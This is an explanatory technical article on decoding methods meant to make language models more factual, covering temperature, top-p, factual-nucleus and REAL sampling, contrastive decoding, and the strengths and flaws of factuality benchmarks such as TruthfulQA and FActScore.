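# Decoding methods that aim to make language models more factual

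## Next-token choice, factual errors and how they are measured

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives every possible next token a probability. A separate rule, called the decoding method, then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model runs again. Since about 2022, researchers have proposed many decoding methods meant to favour true continuations without retraining the model that writes the text. Some make the choice less random, some compare the probabilities of two models or of two layers (stages of computation) inside one model, and others use a classifier or choose among several finished answers.

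### From logits to words

Before there are probabilities there are logits, one raw score per token. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's own probabilities. Lowering T shifts probability toward the tokens with the highest logits, and raising it makes the probabilities more even.

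Suppose a model continuing "The capital of Washington State is" gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.50, "Olympia" 0.40, "Spokane" 0.06 and "Tacoma" 0.04. (The figures are invented, and each name is treated as one token.) The correct answer is Olympia, though Seattle is the state's largest city. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Top-p, or nucleus, sampling keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p, rescales those probabilities to sum to 1, and draws a token from that set.

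| Rule | "Seattle" | "Olympia" | Other cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Sampling, T = 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Sampling, T = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Sampling, T = 2 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 |

Temperature divides every logit by the same number, and top-p only removes the least probable tokens, so neither can rank Olympia above the false answer. The two tokens' logits differ by only ln(0.50/0.40), about 0.22, so a method that shifted the difference by slightly more than that in Olympia's favor would change the greedy answer from false to true.

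*Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), describes the output of greedy decoding as repetitive and overly predictable. This is the main reason to use sampling instead.

### Three sources of error

A model can write "Seattle" because it never learned the fact. Its probabilities would then probably look different from those above, spread over several cities, with Olympia not standing out. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) gives an arithmetic example in which OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 14812 when asked for 1241 × 123, which is 152643. No rule for choosing among tokens can supply a fact missing from the weights. At most, it can make the model more likely to admit ignorance or make it rely more on a supplied document.

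The model may also have learned the fact but rank a falsehood above it, which is the natural reading of the 0.50 and 0.40. Lin and colleagues use the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely under the training text, such as a popular myth. To check that odd wording was not causing the errors, they changed one to three words in each question and asked again. For example, GPT-3 wrongly placed the origin of fortune cookies in China but correctly placed that of chocolate chip cookies in the United States. Performance on the edited questions improved with model size, while on the originals the largest models were generally the least truthful. This is good evidence that the falsehoods come from training, but weaker evidence that the model ranks the true answers just below them. Even a probability of 0.40 for Olympia could mean only that the model associates two cities with the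 state and has not reliably learned which is the capital.

The remaining source of error is chance. If the two probabilities were swapped, so that Olympia had 0.50 and Seattle 0.40, sampling at T = 1 would still produce a wrong city half the time. In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) attribute such errors to top-p sampling, because it applies the same randomness at every step, whether the next token is a name or a filler word.

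Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it removes the errors that occur when sampling happens to pick a wrong token over a more probable correct one. It does harm when the model ranks a wrong answer first. If a model asked for the capital of Washington State gives Seattle the highest probability and Olympia 40%, sampling gives the right answer 40% of the time and greedy decoding never does. To correct that ranking, a method needs another signal that favours Olympia over Seattle, such as one from a weaker model, an earlier layer or a classifier. A signal strong enough to promote a true answer can also demote one that was already ranked first. A single wrong answer does not show whether chance or ranking caused the error, but the token probabilities or many repeated samples can help distinguish the two.

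### Two distinctions

A model's output is factual if it agrees with the world, and faithful if it agrees with a document supplied to the model, whether or not the document is true. If a user pastes in a short story in which Washington's state government has moved to Spokane and asks for the capital, "Spokane" is the faithful answer and "Olympia" the factual one. Papers use both words loosely. Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, observe that work on summarisation and dialogue typically tests "factual consistency", meaning support from a reference text. This is faithfulness in the sense used here. Lee and colleagues define factuality as coherence with a knowledge source, for which they use Wikipedia. In practice, every automatic measure of factuality needs a stand-in for the world, usually Wikipedia or a list of reference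 answers.

The other distinction is between base and instruction-tuned models. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it responds to a question by continuing it, and a common myth can be a very likely continuation. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow instructions, often using human ratings of its answers. This training changes the probabilities that a decoding method starts from. It can also change how often the model declines to answer, and several of the measures below reward declining. A gain measured on a base model may therefore be smaller on the instruction-tuned version.

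### TruthfulQA

Most of the methods have been tested on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions in 38 categories that Lin and colleagues wrote to draw out misconceptions. They targeted the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, discarding questions that it consistently answered correctly. This left 437 questions, and they then wrote 380 similar ones without that filter.

In the main task, the model writes an answer to a question. The answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, and informative if it reduces the uncertainty that the question raises. For example, one question asks what happens if you smash a mirror. The answer that you will have seven years of bad luck gets a truth score of 0. "I have no comment" gets a truth score of 1.0 because it asserts nothing false, but an informativeness score of 0.1 because the question has an answer that the reply doesn't give. With the cut-off at 0.5,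 the reply counts as truthful but not informative. A model that gave this reply to all 817 questions would get a perfect score for truthfulness.

The percentage of truthful answers is of little use without the percentage that are both truthful and informative. With a plain question-and-answer prompt, 20.4% of GPT-3's answers were truthful and 18.2% were both truthful and informative. A prompt that told it to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain raised these figures to 58.1% and 21.4%, so most of the improvement in truthfulness came from declining to answer.

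Not all later papers compute the combined figure the same way. *Adaptive Activation Steering* (2024) multiplies the two percentages, so a model that is truthful on 80% of questions and informative on 90% scores 72%. Multiplying is correct only if the two properties are independent, and in the original data they were far from independent. The smallest UnifiedQA model, a system fine-tuned for question answering, was truthful on 58.0% of questions and informative on 49.2%. Multiplying these gives 28.5%, but only 8.0% of its answers were both truthful and informative.

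Human raters scored the original answers. As a cheaper alternative, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller GPT-3 model, GPT-judge, which matched the human truth labels in 90 to 96% of cases on the main model families. They also fine-tuned a companion model to judge informativeness. GPT-judge did worse on long answers and those with qualifications.

The multiple-choice version drops the writing. An evaluator feeds the model the question with each reference answer in turn and records how probable the model finds that answer. *CHAIR* (2025), a paper on a hallucination classifier, defines the three usual scores clearly:

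- MC1 is the share of questions on which the best true answer scores above every false one.
- MC2 is the total probability of the true answers, after rescaling so that all the listed answers sum to one.
- MC3 is the share of true answers that score above every false one, averaged over questions.

A question with two true answers, given probabilities of 0.35 and 0.10, and two false ones, given 0.30 and 0.25, has an MC1 of 1, an MC2 of 0.45 and an MC3 of 0.5. *Truth-Aware Context Selection* (2024) and *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) instead describe MC2 as the share of questions on which the true answers have a higher total probability than the false ones, so this question would count as 0. *Quantized but Deceptive?* also describes MC3 as requiring every true answer to score higher than every false one, which again gives 0. These descriptions may be less precise than the code behind them,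 but readers cannot safely compare MC2 or MC3 across papers without checking how each paper computed them.

Multiplying all the log-probabilities by a positive constant changes MC2 but not the order of the answers, MC1 or MC3. In the example, a factor of ten raises MC2 from 0.45 to 0.80. *CHAIR* applies a factor of 300 to its scores for MC2. Many of the methods replace probabilities with differences between two distributions. These differences have no natural scale, so a jump in MC2 alone deserves some suspicion.

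### Measures on sentences and longer text

FACTOR, a benchmark by Muhlgay and colleagues, also tests models by having them score given sentences. Each item has a passage, the sentence that followed it, and three false variants of that sentence. InstructGPT, an instruction-tuned GPT-3, wrote the variants by making small edits, such as changing the year a judge took office from 1985 to 1987. The model is right if it gives the true sentence the highest mean log-probability per token, a measure that avoids penalizing sentences merely for being longer. There are 2,994 items from Wikipedia, 1,036 from Reuters news and 236 from expert questions and answers. In a manual check, nearly all the variants were false, but 13 to 16% were not self-consistent, so a model could reject some of them without knowing the fact.

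FactualityPrompts, by Lee and colleagues, tests open-ended generation. The model continues true and false opening sentences, and software compares the continuations with Wikipedia. Named-entity error is the share of names, dates and similar items in the continuation that do not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. Entailment ratio is the share of continuations that a second model judges to follow from retrieved Wikipedia sentences; being compatible with those sentences is not enough. Named-entity error is a crude measure because a true name counts as an error if the article omits it, while "Seattle is the capital of Washington" counts as error-free if the article mentions both places. On 200 continuations, entailment ratio correlated at 0.81 with the labels of an expert, who was one of the paper's authors, and at 0.47 with a majority vote that included two crowd workers. Named-entity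 error correlated at −0.77 and −0.46, respectively.

TriviaQA, a simpler benchmark released in 2017 for reading comprehension, consists of trivia questions with short answers. Decoding studies mostly use it without the accompanying documents to test parametric knowledge (what the model can draw from its weights), and count a response as correct if it matches an accepted name for the correct answer.

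The usual measure for long answers is *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). It splits a text into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and gives the share that a knowledge source supports. A text with 30 atomic facts, 18 of them supported by Wikipedia, scores 60%. In Min and colleagues' tests on biographies, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. They assume that whether the source supports a fact is beyond debate, that all facts count equally and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps all three assumptions. The score measures precision but not recall. It leaves refusals out of the average (ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the prompts), and a model that writes fewer and safer facts scores higher. Accuracy also fell towards the end of a biography,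 so a decoding method could raise the score merely by shortening the text.

### The benchmarks in 2026

These tests date from 2017 to 2023, and researchers still use them. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) reports MC1 as its main TruthfulQA score for comparability. That is a fair reason, but some of the tests' weaknesses are now well documented.

Small differences in TruthfulQA scores mean little. Lin and colleagues estimated that 2 to 6% of their labels would be disputed, and warned that very small differences between models could result from the evaluation alone. With 817 questions, a score near 50% also has a standard error of about 1.7 points, though a comparison of two methods on the same questions can be somewhat more precise.

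The answer options in TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions also contain clues to the correct answer. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could in theory answer 79.6% of the questions correctly without seeing them, for example by picking the odd one out. A working version got about two thirds right. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, responded with a version that has one true and one false option per question. Models did about as well on it as on the old one, which suggests that they had not been exploiting the flaw much. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, then trained a small model on only the options of the new version, and it reached 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

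The odd-one-out trick has little bearing on decoding research that uses MC1 in its original form, because the trick needs all the options in view and MC1 scores each answer separately. The result of Chandak and colleagues is more troubling for methods that train a classifier or a second model on TruthfulQA answers, since these could learn how the true answers are phrased. Methods that don't train on the benchmark are less exposed, although someone usually still has to choose a few settings.

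A separate concern is that a model's training data may include the test material. Muhlgay and colleagues took care to build FACTOR from texts outside the training data of the models they tested, the largest of which had 66 billion parameters. This may not be true of models trained years after the benchmark and its sources went online.

A multiple-choice score does not measure what a model would write. On hard mathematics problems, Chandak and colleagues compared several grading methods with a rule-based check of the model's free answers. Ordinary multiple choice, where the model sees the options, agreed with that check at only 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement reached 0.97 when a small language model compared each free answer with a reference answer. Likelihood scoring of the MC1 kind is a different procedure and may do better or worse, but it doesn't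 evaluate free answers either.

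## Reducing randomness: top-p and factual-nucleus sampling

The simplest way to avoid errors caused by random sampling is to sample less randomly. Lee and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks on five base models with 126 million to 530 billion parameters. Each model continued the 16,000 opening sentences of FactualityPrompts, once with top-p sampling at p = 0.9 and once with greedy decoding. When the opening sentences were true, the largest model's named-entity error fell from 33.3% with top-p to 20.9% with greedy decoding, and its entailment ratio rose from 11.8% to 31.9%. Greedy decoding also reduced the four smaller models' named-entity error by 12 to 15 percentage points.

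The text itself got worse because it became more repetitive. The repetition score, which measures how often continuations end by repeating themselves, rose from 0.1% to 15.9% for the largest model and reached 59% for the smallest. For example, after a sentence about a symptom of lung cancer, the 530-billion-parameter model repeatedly wrote the same sentence about the number of expected diagnoses.

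With greedy decoding, diversity fell from 0.90 to 0.08, measured as the share of four-word sequences that are distinct across ten continuations of the same opening. Greedy decoding writes the same continuation ten times, so its score cannot exceed about 0.10, however varied the text is. The drop doesn't matter to someone who wants a single answer, but text that gets stuck in a loop spoils even a single answer.

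Top-p reduces diversity far less than greedy decoding does. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports the share of distinct two-word sequences in the training data and output of OLMo, an open model. The share was 0.77 in the training data, 0.63 with unrestricted sampling, 0.59 with top-p and 0.34 with greedy decoding.

Greedy decoding also left many errors in place, and random sampling can't have caused them because greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Some errors came from confusing similar names. For example, the 530-billion-parameter model credited the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman, who writes similar books, instead of Nicholas Sparks. Other errors were made up, such as a claim that Samuel Witwer's father is a Lutheran minister.

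### Less randomness late in the sentence

Lee and colleagues looked for a setting between the two extremes. They hypothesize that randomness does more harm late in a sentence than at its beginning, because almost any grammatical opening can still lead to a true statement. "Samuel Witwer's father is" asserts nothing false, and the error only arrives with "a Lutheran minister". Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore lowers the top-p threshold as a sentence proceeds. For the t-th token of a sentence, the threshold is

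p_t = max(ω, p · λ^(t−1))

Here p is the starting threshold, λ is a decay factor below 1, and ω is a lower bound. After each full stop, t resets to 1 and the threshold returns to p.

With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the threshold is 0.90 at the first token, 0.59 at the fifth and 0.35 at the tenth. From the twelfth token on, the decay would take it below 0.30, so it stays at the lower bound of 0.30. The method then takes the top token if its probability is at least 0.30, and samples from several tokens otherwise.

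The hypothesis is less convincing for sentences that begin with the key fact. In the earlier example, the model gives "Olympia" a probability of 0.50 and "Seattle" 0.40. In "The capital of Washington State is Olympia", the city is the seventh token if each word counts as one token. The threshold there is 0.48, so the nucleus contains only "Olympia" and the model always writes the correct city. But if a user asks for the capital and the reply begins with the city, as in "Olympia is the capital", the threshold is still 0.90. Both cities remain in the nucleus, and the model writes "Seattle" 44% of the time, as it would with ordinary top-p.

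The effect of a high threshold at the start of a sentence depends on how far the preceding text has fixed what the sentence must assert. Lee and colleagues tested free continuations, where the text has fixed very little at the start, but a question may fix everything the next sentence must assert. The reset has a similar weakness because the method recognizes a new sentence by the full stop before it. Depending on how the model splits text into tokens, the full stop in "Dr." could restore the threshold to 0.90 just before a name.

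### Results on the 1.3-billion-parameter model

Lee and colleagues did most of their decoding experiments on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, adding the three parts of the method one at a time. These are the results on true openings, with p = 0.9 throughout and λ = 0.9 wherever there is decay:

| Decoding method | Named-entity error | Entailment ratio | Diversity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
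| Top-p | 52.4% | 2.9% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| Decay only | 41.1% | 10.8% | 0.43 | 30.7% |
| Decay and reset | 41.5% | 10.3% | 0.52 | 10.3% |
| Decay, reset and bound of 0.3 | 42.1% | 10.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |
| Decay, reset and bound of 0.7 | 46.2% | 5.0% | 0.78 | 1.2% |
| Greedy | 39.9% | 12.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |

Greedy decoding reduced the error by 12.5 points. With a bound of 0.3, the full method reduced it by 10.3 points and looped far less often than greedy decoding. Most of the improvement in repetition came from the reset. Raising the bound to 0.7 restored most of the diversity but raised the error by about four points. Every setting involved a trade-off, and even at the better ones, only about one continuation in ten followed from the retrieved Wikipedia sentences.

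The table gives little evidence about whether the reset lets errors back in. Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024) point out in *REAL Sampling* that the benchmark's code checks only the first generated sentence. A reset normally takes effect after that sentence, so it could hardly have changed the measured error. Chang and colleagues also scored three sentences per continuation in their own experiments and found much the same overall pattern.

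Top-p sampling at p = 0.9 is also too weak a baseline, because a user who wants fewer errors can lower p. Lee and colleagues therefore ran top-p at values from 0.9 down to 0.3. Factual-nucleus sampling always had a lower named-entity error at the same level of diversity or repetition. Of their experiments, this one comes closest to testing the hypothesis, because it compares randomness concentrated at the start of sentences with randomness spread evenly.

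Chang and colleagues only partly reproduced this advantage on Pythia 6.9B, an open base model, where the method beat top-p at low diversity but not across the whole range. They also question whether errors cluster late in sentences in every language, or in computer code.

### Sampling gains and training gains

Lee and colleagues' main result is a larger improvement than any of these. The 530-billion-parameter model's named-entity error fell from 33.3% to 14.5%, mostly because of additional training on Wikipedia. They put the article's title before each sentence, so that a sentence beginning with "He" still identified its subject, and trained the model only on the second half of each sentence. With top-p at 0.9 before and after, this training alone cut the error to 18.3%. Switching the trained model to factual-nucleus sampling cut it by another 3.8 points, but also reduced diversity from 0.68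 to 0.33.

On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the same training lowered the error under top-p from 52.4% to 31.6%, and factual-nucleus sampling lowered it by another 8.0 points, to 23.6%. Without the training, factual-nucleus sampling lowered the error by 10.3 points. The gain from training may be somewhat overstated, because Wikipedia was both the training text and the standard for scoring.

### REAL sampling: setting p from expected uncertainty

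Counting tokens since the last full stop is a crude way to guess where a model is likely to go wrong. A more obvious signal is the entropy of the next-token distribution, −Σ p(i) log p(i), which is zero when one token has all the probability and high when many tokens share it. But entropy can be high either because the model has not learned a fact, such as who wrote a film, or because many words would be acceptable, as at the start of a sentence. Lowering p helps in the first case but needlessly restricts the text in the second.

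REAL sampling tries to separate uncertainty caused by the model's missing knowledge from uncertainty caused by an open-ended text. It does this by estimating the entropy, or uncertainty about the next word, that a much larger model would have. Larger models usually have lower entropy. If entropy falls steeply with model size at some point in a text, a good answer probably exists and the current model has not learned it well. If small and large models have about the same entropy, the text itself leaves the next word open.

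Chang and colleagues recorded the next-token entropies of seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on Wikipedia and web text. They then trained the smallest one to predict, from the preceding text, a curve of entropy against model size. The level at which the curve flattens out estimates the entropy of an infinitely large model. (The methods in the next section also exploit differences between model sizes, but apply them to the scores of individual tokens.) If d is the gap between the predicted entropy of the 6.9-billion-parameter model and that limit, the threshold is

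p = exp(−d/T)

T controls the trade-off between factuality and diversity, and is separate from the softmax temperature. With T = 2, a gap of 0 gives a threshold of 1, a gap of 1 gives 0.61, and a gap of 3 gives 0.22.

Chang and colleagues prove a limited guarantee for the method. Suppose an ideal threshold g keeps every true token and excludes every false one. If the estimate of d is exact and the true tokens already have the right relative probabilities, p never exceeds g^(1/T). With T = 1, p therefore never exceeds g. With T = 2, which they used in their human evaluation, an ideal threshold of 0.5 allows a p of up to 0.71, so false tokens can get in even if both assumptions hold.

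On FactualityPrompts, REAL sampling outperformed top-p and two other truncation methods at every level of diversity, but the differences were modest. With REAL sampling at T = 2, Pythia 6.9B had a named-entity error of 38.9% and an entailment ratio of 9.4%. Top-p at p = 0.6, which had similar diversity, gave 40.2% and 7.9%. Human raters compared continuations of 100 true openings and scored REAL sampling higher for factuality in 26% of comparisons and lower in 20.5%, with ties in the rest. That difference was not significant in the paper's test, but the difference in overall quality was (29.5% against 17%).

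The ablations raise doubts about how much of the gain comes from extrapolating to an infinite model. Chang and colleagues removed that step and set p from the small model's prediction of the large model's entropy. This version did worse than full REAL sampling, particularly at low diversity, but better than both top-p and a version that used the large model's actual entropy. They suggest that the small model averages over similar contexts and so learns which kinds of token are generally hard to predict, such as the first word of a name. If so, factual-nucleus sampling may work partly because names and dates tend to come after the opening words of a sentence, and a method that recognizes names and dates directly should do better.

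REAL sampling added about 11% to generation time in an unoptimized implementation. Training the predictor requires a family of at least three models of different sizes trained on the same data, but the predictor trained on Pythia also improved two models from other families, OPT-6.7B and OpenLLaMA2-7B.

### Temperature and accuracy in newer models

Temperature is among the most commonly used controls on sampling, as Wang and colleagues note, and most of the recent evidence concerns it. In *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) asked five instruction-tuned models short factual questions without documents, ten times at each temperature setting from 0.2 to 2.0. Every model's accuracy fell steadily as temperature rose. Some of the smaller Llama models lost over 60% of their accuracy, while GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-14B lost less.

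However, they kept only questions that the model had answered correctly at temperature 0, so accuracy was almost bound to fall at higher temperatures. The selection excluded questions that greedy decoding gets wrong but sampling sometimes gets right. The experiment therefore measures how consistently a model repeats its correct answers as temperature rises, but it cannot show which temperature gives the most correct answers overall. So it does not really contradict a 2024 study by Renze and Guven, which Fastowski and colleagues cite as finding that temperatures between 0 and 1.6 had no significant effect on problem-solving accuracy.

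*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) avoids this selection by comparing temperatures 0 and 1 on all 1,094 of its questions about little-known facts. It tests four recent open models: Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3.6-35B, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma-4-31B. The share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point for every model, and no change was statistically significant. Qwen3.6, for example, gave complete answers to 15.8% of questions at temperature 0 and 16.0% at temperature 1.

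Such a result could occur because sampling gets some questions wrong when the correct answer ranks first and gets about as many right when it ranks second. It could also occur because the models put nearly all their probability on one answer, so sampling and greedy decoding rarely differ.

Data from Chetvergov, Solovev and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, point to the second explanation for many models. They asked 18 open instruction-tuned models multiple-choice questions drawn from Wikidata, then repeated a tenth of the questions under 37 changes of random seed, temperature, top-p and top-k (which keeps a fixed number of top tokens). Each model's largest fall in accuracy ranged from 0.5 points for SOLAR-10.7B to 15.7 for Ministral-8B, and some changes raised accuracy by up to 9.3 points. The models' ranking stayed fairly stable.

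In six of the models, the chosen answer had an average probability above 85%, and no change of settings moved their accuracy by more than 5 points when averaged over 14 subject areas. The accuracy of the four most sensitive models moved by 11 to 17 points, and their average probabilities were between 45% and 64%. None of the six confident models got more than 47% of the questions right. Their errors are mostly wrong answers with high probability, which less random sampling cannot remove. Chetvergov and colleagues call this part of their study exploratory, and the answers were single letters, so it provides little evidence about long text.

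One would expect randomness to cause more factual errors in long text, since every additional name or date is another chance to pick a wrong token. Recent evidence on long text is limited. *Can Hallucinations Help?* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions of molecules became less factually consistent as temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9.

Several other studies measure faithfulness to a supplied document, and they give less support to the usual advice to set temperature to zero. The largest, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), tested 35 open models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. A program generated the documents from a database of invented facts, so every question had a known answer. Some questions were about people or things that did not appear in the documents, so any specific answer to them was a fabrication.

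Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in roughly 60% of cases, but for most models a higher temperature reduced fabrication. It also made endless loops much rarer. In the most extreme case, they were 48 times as common at temperature 0 as at 1.0, so the repetition that Lee and colleagues saw in 2022 has not entirely disappeared. But temperature mattered much less than the choice of model. For the six models that Roig reports in detail, accuracy varied by 1.3 to 3.6 points across the four temperatures, while the gap between the best and worst of the 35 models was 72 points.

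Smaller studies also find weak effects. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), the similarity between answers and a reference barely changed between temperatures 0 and 1 for most models, but Falcon-7B's dropped from 0.60 to 0.47 on one dataset. *Grounded Optimization* (2026) used GPT-4.1-nano to rewrite personal documents and detected an average of 2.48 hallucinations per document at temperature 0 and 1.80 at temperature 1. The paper rightly treats this apparent improvement with caution, because the spread between documents was larger than either average.

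None of these 2025 and 2026 studies tests factual-nucleus sampling. The latest test appears to be from 2024, on Pythia 6.9B, so the method's value for current instruction-tuned models is unknown. It may help little on short answers from confident models, because greedy decoding, top-p at 0.9 and factual-nucleus sampling all pick the top token whenever its probability is 0.9 or more. Long answers from less confident models leave more room for improvement, and a fair test on them would include a low fixed temperature and a lower fixed p among the baselines.

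## Contrasting a strong model with a weak one

Sampling less randomly cannot help when a model ranks a false answer first, but contrastive decoding can change the ranking. It runs a strong and a weak language model on the same text and favours tokens that are much more probable under the strong model than under the weak one. Li, Holtzman and colleagues introduced the method in *Contrastive Decoding* (2022), and called the strong model the expert and the weak one the amateur.

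Li and colleagues wanted to generate long text that is fluent and coherent. Greedy decoding tends to loop and sampling tends to drift off topic, and small models have both faults more often than large ones. They reasoned that subtracting a small model's token scores from a large model's would remove these faults. They also expected the subtraction to favour facts that only the large model had learned. In their opening example, greedy decoding would repeat "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", while the subtraction selects the correct token, "1961", although the large model gives it a probability of only 0.1.

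### The log ratio and the plausibility constraint

The original score for token i is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities:

score(i) = log p_E(i) − log p_A(i)

Here p_E is the expert's probability and p_A is the amateur's. Choosing tokens by this score alone produces nonsense. In the same illustration, the expert gives the token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion, but the amateur's probability is about 37,500 times smaller, so "NetMessage" gets the highest score. The score also undervalues easy tokens. After "unic", both models give the rest of "unicorn" a probability of about 0.99, so the log ratio is almost zero and bad continuations can score higher.

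Li and colleagues therefore added a plausibility constraint, which excludes every token whose probability under the expert is below a fraction α of the top token's:

p_E(i) ≥ α · max p_E

With α set to 0.1, the constraint removes "NetMessage". It also protects "unicorn", because when one token has a probability above 1/(1 + α), or about 0.91, the constraint removes all the others. Without the constraint, GPT-2 XL's score on MAUVE, an automatic measure of how closely generated text resembles human text, fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

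The same protection also covers confident errors. If the expert gives a false answer a probability above 0.91, the decoder must choose it, whatever probabilities the amateur assigns. This limit may matter in practice, because some of the models that Chetvergov and colleagues tested were often wrong with high confidence.

The constraint can also make the contrast look more effective than it is. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025), a study of models that answer questions about images, attributes some reported gains from contrastive methods to the constraint alone. The constraint excludes the less probable answer, which makes random sampling nearly the same as greedy decoding. A fair test of the contrast therefore needs a greedy baseline, or one that samples under the same constraint.

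On text quality, the original results were good. Human raters preferred the contrastive continuations to those from top-p sampling, on average 2.6 times as often for coherence and 1.4 times as often for fluency. Su and Xu (2022), in *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding*, then found that raters preferred a rival method, contrastive search, in 65 to 68.5% of comparisons. That method needs only one model and penalizes tokens that resemble the preceding text too closely. (Su had helped to develop it.)

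None of these evaluations measured truth, and coherent text can be false. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the prompt is about a 1991 *Sonic the Hedgehog* game. The contrastive continuation stays on topic, unlike the top-p one, but it calls the game a successor to *Sonic 3 & Knuckles*, which came out in 1994.

### A weighted contrast

Most later work on accuracy uses a milder version, in which the expert's own preferences keep more influence. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, combine the two models' logits as

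z(i) = (1 + β) · z_E(i) − β · z_A(i)

and keep the plausibility constraint. In terms of probabilities, before rescaling, this gives each token a weight of

p_E(i) · (p_E(i) / p_A(i))^β

At β = 0 this is the expert's ordinary distribution. As β grows, the ratio dominates and the method approaches the original score.

Suppose the expert is the model from the earlier Washington State example and an amateur has the probabilities below. The figures are again invented and rounded. The table adds Tumwater, a small city next to Olympia, as a rare token. With α = 0.1, the constraint excludes every token to which the expert assigns a probability below 0.05.

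| Token | Expert | Amateur | Ratio | Weight at β = 0.5 | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Seattle" | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| "Olympia" | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4.0 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| "Spokane" | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| "Tacoma" | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.04 | excluded |
| "Tumwater" | 0.001 | 0.000000001 | 1,000,000 | 1.00 | excluded |

The contrast moves Olympia from second place to first, and any β above about 0.13 would do this. Tumwater has the highest ratio and the highest weight, so only the constraint excludes it. Such cases should be rarer with the weighted form. At β = 0.5, "NetMessage" would get a weight of less than one in a million.

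Olympia scores highest here because the amateur has not learned the fact. When both models have learned it, the same calculation can favor a wrong answer. Suppose that, for the capital of France, the expert gives "Paris" 0.85 and "Lyon" 0.10, while the amateur gives them 0.90 and 0.02. Lyon passes the constraint, whose cut-off is 0.085. Its ratio is 5, compared with 0.94 for Paris, so the original score selects Lyon. With β = 0.5, the weights are 0.83 for Paris and 0.22 for Lyon, so greedy decoding still selects Paris. But sampling would produce Lyon about 21% of the time, roughly twice as often as sampling from the expert alone. A β above about 1.3 would put Lyon first.

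In both examples, the contrast promotes the answer to which the amateur assigns a lower probability. The formula does not distinguish a fact that only the expert has learned from a mistake to which only the expert assigns a high probability.

### Better reasoning, slightly worse recall

O'Brien and Lewis tested the weighted form on LLaMA-65B, a base model from 2023, with a 1.5-billion-parameter amateur and β = 0.5. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, accuracy rose from 51.0% to 56.8%. The 7-, 13- and 30-billion-parameter LLaMA models gained 3.6 to 8.1 points.

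Contrastive decoding lowered LLaMA-65B's accuracy on two tests of factual recall, from 60.0% to 57.8% on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test, and from 72.2% to 69.9% on TriviaQA. Many of the answers marked wrong on TriviaQA were right, because its lists of accepted answers are incomplete. O'Brien and Lewis checked 100 rejected answers from each method and estimated corrected scores of 85.8% for greedy decoding and 83.7% for contrastive decoding, so the gap stayed at about two points. They reused the settings from the reasoning tests, and a smaller β might have reduced accuracy less.

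The gain on GSM8K seems to come from the way the model works through a problem. It disappeared when the prompt contained no worked solutions to imitate. With the contrast, the model copied less of the question into its solution. In 100 problems that O'Brien and Lewis checked by hand, it also skipped fewer steps and misunderstood fewer questions, but made eight arithmetic errors instead of four. These differences are too small to establish much, but accuracy also slipped from 58.4% to 57.6% in a separate test of bare arithmetic, such as multiplication. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of academic and professional subjects, the contrast made almost no difference (63.5% against 63.4%).

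Accuracy also depends on the strength of the contrast, β. LLaMA-65B scored 57.7% on GSM8K at β = 0.25 but only 44.6% at β = 1, well below its score with greedy decoding.

### Choosing the amateur

The amateur must make the same kinds of mistakes as the expert but have fewer of its strengths. Li and colleagues got their best text by using the largest model in a family as the expert and the smallest as the amateur. When they replaced the amateur with a table of three-word frequencies, quality fell because the table's mistakes did not resemble the expert's.

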